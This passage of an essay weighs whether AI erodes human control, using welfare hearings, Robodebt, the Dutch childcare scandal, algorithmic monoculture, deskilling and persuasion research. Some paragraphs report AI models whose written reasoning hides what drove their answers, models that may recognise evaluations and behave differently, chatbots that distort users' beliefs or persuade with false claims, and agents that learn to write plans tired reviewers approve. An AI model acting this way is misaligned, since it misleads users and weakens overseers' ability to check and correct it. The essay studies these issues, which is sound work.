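The comparison with 1995 also combines the effects of a change in the law and the model. Congress ended the guarantee of payment decades before the office bought its model, so AI didn't cause that part of her loss. To find the model's effect, we have to compare the 2026 office with an otherwise identical office without a model.

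Suppose caseworkers in one office work without the model. They wrongly suspend payments to 60 of every 1,000 families and take an average of 30 days to correct each mistake. Caseworkers in a second office use the model and wrongly suspend payments to only 40 of every 1,000, but they take an average of 90 days to work out what went wrong and fix it. For every 1,000 families, wrongful suspensions add up to 1,800 days without payments in the first office and 3,600 in the second. The model makes a wrongful suspension less likely but harder to reverse. A mother might reasonably prefer either office, depending on how long she could manage without the money.

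The 1955 arrangement fails Pettit's minimum, because she depends on the caseworker's opinion of her and may lose her income before anyone hears her side. The 1995 arrangement probably passes. Whether the 2026 arrangement passes depends on the hearing. If the hearing officer can demand the evidence behind the warning, check it and restore her payments, nobody has arbitrary power over her in this respect. If the officer only confirms that the model issued a warning, whoever runs the model has arbitrary power over her, much as the caseworker did in 1955. By this standard, the end of the guarantee is a loss only if officials can use it to treat her arbitrarily.

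She has gained more control than she has lost over 71 years, but her control has declined over the last 31. Someone asking whether she needs help now will probably care more about the last 31 years, while someone asking whether modern government has been a mistake should look at both periods.

The 1995 column may overstate how much control people had. In *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context*, Taylor compares the differences between asylum judges with those between officials who decide disability claims, and describes the "unhappy history" of attempts to reform the disability system. A claimant in 1995 could have formal rights and still find that the outcome depended heavily on which official read her file.

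### Does a lack of full control mean there is nothing to lose?

Control comes in degrees, so people can lose some of it even if, as the continuity view argues, nobody ever had full control. British employees who decided how to do their work but not how much they were paid had partial control, and many of them lost part of it. The 1995 claimant could not write the rules, but she would have been worse off without a hearing.

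The argument holds for people who had none of a particular power. A Black citizen whom officials kept from voting in 1955 had no effective vote to lose to a machine. It is also true that people can't lose more control than they had. If the American public had only a small influence on policy in 1990, the greatest possible loss of that influence is also small. But the last of that influence may matter more than the rest. Someone who can veto only the very worst proposals has little influence by most measures, but would be in much greater danger without that veto.

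The erosion view goes wrong in a similar way if its supporters compare real machines with imagined officials who, before AI, read every file carefully, gave honest reasons and corrected mistakes. The Colombian applicants' chances in Miami depended heavily on which judge they got. A fair critic of an automated asylum system would compare its mistakes with those of the actual judges, including the one who granted 5 per cent of applications.

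Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on such an ideal past. But supporters of the erosion view who say that people are losing control "over society" should specify which people had that control, when they had it and what they could do with it. We can answer all three questions for the welfare claimant's hearing. In 1970, claimants gained the right to a hearing before their payments were stopped, which let them keep their income while they challenged a decision. That right will still be worth having in 2026 if the person who conducts the hearing can overrule the model.

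## How does an AI system differ from a market or a bureaucracy?

Writers who think AI is something new often start from the fact that markets and bureaucracies depend on many people who can disagree with one another. A hearing, for example, protects a welfare claimant because the person who conducts it can disagree with the rest of the office. These writers also point to how fast machines act, how widely one model can spread, and how hard it is to check a machine's explanations.

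### People who can refuse

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make public policy as well as carry it out. They have too little time for their cases, their rules don't cover every situation, and supervisors see little of what they do. A police officer, for example, decides which speeding drivers to fine and which to warn. The freedom to make such choices is called street-level discretion, and Lipsky thought that thousands of these choices add up to the policy that citizens experience.

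Computers can remove officials' discretion over individual cases. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large public agencies in which the officials who dealt with those cases had disappeared. If a camera photographs a number plate and a computer posts the fine, no officer hears the driver's excuse. The key people in such an agency are its system analysts and software designers. In their account, discretion passes from many officials to these few designers, who don't meet the citizens affected. Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but they asked who would control the designers' discretion and how difficult cases would get fair treatment.

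A border officer in Berlin used this kind of discretion to let through a crowd that an automatic gate, set to open only for valid papers, would have stopped. On the evening of 9 November 1989, an East German party spokesman mistakenly announced that citizens could cross the border immediately. Thousands went to the crossing at Bornholmer Strasse, where Harald Jäger, a lieutenant colonel in the secret police, was in charge of passport control. He telephoned his superiors repeatedly, but they told him only to let out the noisiest people and stamp their papers so that they couldn't come back. At about 11.30 p.m., afraid that people would be hurt in the crush, he had the barrier raised on his own authority.

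However, Jäger had helped to enforce the border for more than two decades before that night, and many officials have never refused an order. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, was ordered to massacre the Jews of Józefów in Poland. He offered to excuse men who felt unable to take part. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen accepted at first, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people that day. Officials also use discretion against the people they deal with, as those who ran literacy tests in the American South did. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, suggests that using computers to replace or guide officials' discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

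The dozen men in Poland who refused to shoot saved nobody, because hundreds of others were willing. But Jäger was able to open the border, because he controlled a gate and his superiors had no time to replace him. Human staff are therefore an unreliable protection, but an institution that automates their jobs loses the chance that one of them will refuse.

AI models can refuse too, because their developers train them to reject some requests. But copies of a model tend to refuse the same things, and the developer decides what those are. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that a government that buys such a model transfers some authority over values from elected officials to the company. Well-designed refusals could block an unlawful order in every office at once, but badly designed ones could block a lawful policy or let an unlawful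 order through everywhere.

### Machines that act faster than people can review

On 6 May 2010, an American investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the firm used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which took account of price and involved some manual trading, had taken more than five hours.

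At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. No supervisor could have reviewed those trades as they happened. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

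The 2010 crash was also a market failure, so it is awkward evidence for a difference between machines and markets. The damage came from the way many traders' orders affected one another, and no program had to malfunction. Markets also crashed before computers existed. In October 1929 the ticker, which printed share prices, ran hours late, so many investors sold without knowing the current price. Like traders in 2010, they could not keep up with events. Shares then took about 25 years to regain their earlier peak, whereas most of the 2010 fall was over in half an hour.

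The speed of a system affects which remedies work. In 1929 a broker could still telephone a client before selling, but in 2010 any useful check had to be in place before the crash began. Regulators could set up such a check because trading passes through exchanges, which they can order to pause. It would be harder to pause many AI agents that deal directly with one another across different companies. A column in NDTV Profit argues that the next big crisis may come from thousands of agents that each do what their designers intended but interact in ways nobody expected. People might then still have the authority to intervene but be unable to do so in time.

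### One error in many places

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field contains the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm that both firms share. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

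The table gives invented scores for the average quality of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own judgment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgment | 72 | 70 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 78 | 71 |

As with the two banks that stopped reviewing loans, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 71 instead of 72. When both use the same ranking, the firm that hires second must take the next person on it, even if the algorithm ranked that person too high. A second, independent ranking might have corrected the mistake.

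Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, some algorithm more accurate than the firms' own judgment will have this effect. Not every shared algorithm has it, since a nearly perfect one would benefit both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But overall welfare can stay high even if every firm turns down the same few applicants.

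Firms could avoid sharing an algorithm by buying from different companies, but this helps only if the companies' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

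More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one test, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If two judges are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, both will be wrong in 0.64 per cent of cases when their errors are unrelated, and in nearly 5 per cent when the correlation is 0.56.

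By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* provide as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. An appeal from one of these models to another would therefore be a much weaker check than it appears. Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped far less between advanced models and smaller, less accurate ones. On the same test, adding five smaller models to a panel of six advanced ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90 to 91.5 per cent, though GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent by themselves.

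Copies of one model are usually even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters would, and a market made up of them was slightly less accurate than a single copy.

Some of this agreement may arise because independent models, like students, tend to fail on the same hard questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and found that much of the excess agreement disappeared or reversed once they allowed for difficulty. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the method will miss the monoculture it is supposed to detect. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from a separate group of models,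 and on one of their two tests, allowing for difficulty hardly changed the correlation between advanced models.

The evidence comparing models with people is weaker. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two people who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never shared information. Results also vary by task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports close correlations between most of the models, but a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

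Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, almost every applicant would have had an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent had none. But 20 firms with perfect judgement and the same job to fill would all interview the same quarter and leave out 75 per cent, so to identify the harm we need to know how many of the rejected applicants were suitable.

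A uniform rulebook also repeats its mistakes everywhere. Alabama's welfare rule about mothers' relationships removed about 16,000 children from the programme in under three years, without any computer model. But everyone could read the rule, and the Supreme Court ended it for the whole state with one decision. An error shared by several companies' models may have no text that a court could strike down. If a single agency uses a single model, though, correcting an error might be as easy as changing the rule was, provided somebody finds it.

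### Reasons from officials and explanations from models

When officials lie about their reasons, other people can sometimes expose the lie. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Opponents sued and obtained emails and testimony showing that his staff had looked for a department to request the question. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that his reason appeared contrived, and the question stayed off the census. The process worked because officials had a legal duty to give a genuine reason, kept records and had to answer questions under oath.

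A language model can explain its answers on request, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average. That model is now old, but the result shows that a fluent explanation is not enough to establish how a model reached its answer.

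People have a similar weakness. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none mentioned its position. Crooked Timber (2026) argues that opacity is not unique to AI, because human minds are often opaque to each other and even to themselves. Testers can at least give a model the same case again with one fact changed, as in the bank's postcode test, whereas an official who has already decided a case can't forget it and start afresh.

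Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that people may be losing the ability to understand AI. They describe two kinds of opacity, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and improve other AI systems, so people see better results but not how they came about. Interactional opacity arises when AI agents communicate with each other in ways that drift from human language and reasoning. Horvitz and West also warn that models may recognise when they are being evaluated and respond with what the evaluator expects. If so, rerunning a case would be less informative, because the model might behave differently in actual use.

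Bureaucracies also develop jargon, and firms hide faults from inspectors, but their members are people, so an outsider can learn the jargon or persuade an insider to talk. If Horvitz and West are right, AI systems may come to work in ways that no insider understands. This is more a warning than a measured loss, and they think even partial understanding can help people catch problems early. They also propose that systems that help build other systems should produce explanations people can examine, though these would need independent checks.

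Opacity also makes it harder for people to resist how they are classified. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, point out that people can organise against a category only if they know it exists. American lenders once marked poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods on maps and refused to lend there, a practice called redlining. Anyone who looked at a map could see it. A credit score is harder to fight because each person has a different one. Some newer systems use signals as obscure as the average charge of someone's phone battery, and people grouped in this way are unlikely to organise. But visibility didn't guarantee influence, and Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that older bureaucracies often heard the public's complaints and ignored them.

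### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits according to what people earn each fortnight, while its tax office records what they earn in a year. From 2015, in a scheme later known as Robodebt, the government used a computer system to compare the two sets of records. If the records didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

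Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$13,000, so the average is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300, the system uses that average to calculate that she was overpaid A$100 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job. She gets a demand for A$1,300 that she doesn't owe and has to find old payslips to disprove it.

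Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week. But ministers and senior officials chose to treat an average as proof of a debt, and went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful.

People inside the system objected early. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme, told her managers and then the head of the department that the debts were wrong. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. An appeal would have brought the issue into open court. The department did not appeal, and it kept sending demands to other people. In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government stopped relying on averages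 alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A later judgment put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but were given no reasons for the scores, so they did not know what to look for.

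People made the decisions that ruined families. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid her small share of the cost might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading for years. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups. In 2014 they cut off about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used.

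Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented some of those families, began to challenge the authority that year. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the families, and Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, advised it to compensate them. Her superiors ignored the advice. Journalists and two members of parliament kept up the pressure, and in October 2019 the court abandoned the all-or-nothing interpretation. The government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

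### What each view can claim

Robodebt is good evidence for the erosion view on discretion and scale. Staff who would once have checked a case before demanding money no longer did, and one mistaken assumption affected hundreds of thousands of people. Taylor understood the error and objected, but the system could send letters without her. The Dutch model supports the erosion view on opacity, because officials could see whom it flagged as suspect but not why.

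Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted because senior people ignored warnings and avoided a public ruling, not because the machine was opaque. Its calculation was simple enough for a recipient to redo on paper. In the Netherlands, officials and judges created and defended the harshest rule without help from a model. In the Windrush scandal, British officials caused similar harm without a scoring model by demanding decades of paperwork from people who had lived in the country legally since childhood. The Australian and Dutch demands for money went out in weeks, but lawyers, courts, journalists and politicians took years to stop the practices. They used the remedies that defenders of the continuity view recommend.

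Neither scandal involved a modern language model, but a 2025 case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs did. A software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, a group the Trump administration set up to cut spending, used language models to decide which of the department's contracts were "munchable", meaning that it could cancel them. ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool had marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. The tool examined only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it wrongly valued some 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. The engineer, who had no experience of health care, said that nobody should follow his code's recommendations without human review.

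The department said that its staff reviewed the contracts before any decision. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one for a machine used in cancer research, but could not establish how far the tool had influenced those decisions. The case combines a single flawed method, thousands of quick judgments and reviewers who may have had little time. Yet the instructions to the models were in plain English, and outsiders could find the faults once someone had leaked the code.

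## Do people keep their own judgment when a machine advises them?

Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs could reject any recommendation on the engineer's list of contracts. But people who are free to overrule a machine may still agree with it out of habit. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available information shows that it is wrong. A pilot shows this bias if he shuts down a healthy engine because of a warning light, even though the gauges look normal.

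Agreeing with a machine is often sensible, though. Suppose a loan officer judges 80 of every 100 applications correctly and a model judges 90 correctly. If she always copies the model, she gets ten more right than she would alone. But she also repeats all ten of its mistakes, so the bank no longer has a check on the model. To detect automation bias, researchers have to look at cases where the machine is wrong and the person could have noticed.

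### Following a machine's advice

In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received sound suggestions throughout, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors who saw the errors scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The course evidently didn't protect them from bad suggestions. But every doctor had some advice, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done alone.

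*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews several reasons why people accept wrong suggestions from machines. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. People also take shortcuts when they have too much to read, and may treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust a machine's output, particularly after seeing it make errors. In a 2024 paper, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Trusting AI too much and trusting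 it too little may both help to explain this result.

Researchers can test whether people defer to machines more than to each other by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its label. In an experiment published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them a second estimate and let them revise their own. Those who thought the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 per cent for those who thought it came from other people. But the other people were not experts. In a later experiment, professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than the general public did, and were less accurate as a result.

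With language models, labeling a message as machine-written may matter less. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. This suggests that people don't give AI special authority in politics, but also that telling them that AI wrote an argument does little to reduce its influence.

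### Losing a skill

People who stop doing a task may get worse at it and then find it harder to check the machine or take the task back. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

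The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared only colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of patients (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

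However, the researchers observed a change over time and didn't compare these doctors with others who never used AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients' age and sex between the two periods, but other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies from that period, counting those done with AI, and only 795 from the first. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per patient didn't change.

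*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A larger, more recent trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

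| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more with AI, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. However, some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and they had gained up to two years of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

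Both studies may be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, those in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors work without the system. If so, doctors may perform worst when the system first fails.

Patients may still be better off overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they didn't. Suppose a clinic gains those 8 points whenever the system is on and loses the 6 points lost in Poland whenever it is off. The clinic would then find adenomas in more patients than before only if it used the system for at least 43 per cent of them. But the gain may be smaller than 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether some doctors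 in such trials did worse without AI because they had grown used to it, which would make the system look better than it is. Zhou's own hospital saw no significant benefit in a three-month trial and stopped using its system.

### Handing over personal choices

Doctors can check their work against laboratory results, but someone deciding whether to leave her husband has no similar check. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

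One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. If she asks it to write her comment to the planners, the comment might express a view she doesn't hold. Losing a skill isn't always disempowering under this definition, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS.

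Sharma and colleagues could rarely see what users valued or what they did later, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to filter the conversations and rate this potential from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. In these, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was plotting against her. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018 per cent, users appeared to have acted against their own values, and some regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written.

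These rates are low, but if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent of them is 76,000. The rates also vary by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

Users often liked these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, perhaps because many of them said they regretted it. A company that trained its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. But as Sharma and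 colleagues acknowledge, people may also simply want someone else to decide.

Anthropic was studying its own product, in which it has a commercial interest in low numbers, and it used its own models as judges. But two of the four authors work elsewhere and also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had reason to look hard for a problem. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale. This is a loose standard, since "moderate" counts as agreement with "severe". Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the models, and other companies could run the same analysis, but outsiders can't reread the private conversations.

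The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users rated. The increase might reflect changes in Claude, in the people who left ratings or in how willing they were to discuss personal problems. Since the main sample consisted of single conversations, it can't show whether the same person gradually relied on Claude for more of their decisions.

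### Changing someone's mind

People can also lose control of a choice when someone else uses a machine to persuade them. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gave several reasons to expect AI to be good at this, including that it can draft many replies and pick the most convincing, and that it never gets tired. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in four experiments, which involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

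In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants an AI or a human partner and didn't tell them which they had. The table shows how many points each group of human partners shifted opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how many more points the AI systems shifted them.

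| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | Additional shift with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and AI increased them by about 21p.

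The AI's main advantage seems to have been the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree on whether AI also gains from tailoring its arguments to the individual.

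A large shift in opinion isn't necessarily a loss of control, because a person who changes her mind after learning new facts is using her judgment. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants seemed largely unable to tell when the AI was making things up. Participants were therefore responding partly to the number of claims the AI made, whether or not they were true.

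Most of the effect didn't last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation rarely changes someone's politics for good, but these experiments didn't test what happens when someone talks to a persuasive chatbot every day for a year.

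### Approving an agent's actions

Unlike an adviser, which only makes recommendations, an AI agent carries out a task itself and asks a person for permission at certain steps, such as before deleting a file or sending a payment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this person soon stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The person has other work to do, the agent produces more text than they can read, and most requests are harmless. The less they do themselves, the less they understand what the agent is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

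Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent by treating each approval as evidence that the agent did well, the agent also learns from careless approvals. It may then learn to write confident, simple plans that tired people approve.

Mitchell and colleagues propose designing both the software and the job around the limits of human attention. Developers could let agents take routine actions freely and ask permission only for serious ones, group related actions so that users can judge them together, and have users record their own decision before they see the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, make them practise the task without AI, plant occasional errors to see whether they notice, and choose reviewers who don't gain from approving. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance,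 and that users may dislike software that makes them think harder.

A programmer with 40 minutes a day to review an agent's work has 12 seconds per request if the agent asks permission 200 times. If it asks only ten times, she has four minutes per request, enough to understand most of them, but nobody checks the other 190 actions beforehand. Asking less often therefore works only if someone has correctly identified the dangerous actions in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people can't approve every action in long tasks and recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. It would also relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable, but on Mitchell and colleagues' account, the reviewer is likely to be losing the skill to notice mistakes by then.

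One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise a step in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from people's own accounts of losing concentration. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives their argument some support, since it warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want. But it also found that practitioners adjusted how closely they watched an agent to the task's risk and importance, so not all of them had stopped paying attention.

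### Advice that improves decisions

Good advice can give people more control by helping them understand a choice or correct a mistake. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a system that checked clinicians' notes and warned them about possible errors. They gave it to randomly chosen clinicians and compared results over 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI, like Anthropic, was studying its own product. Clinicians made each decision before the system checked it, which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

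AI can also improve people's understanding of politics. In experiments with 2,858 people, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others in which AI also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. Whether such conversations improve someone's judgment depends on what the AI's operators have instructed it to argue for.

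The benefits are often largest for people with the least access to expertise. In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Similarly, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may learn from a chatbot that she can challenge an eviction. This gives her an option she would otherwise have missed, even if the chatbot writes her whole letter.

### Deferring to doctors, lawyers and priests

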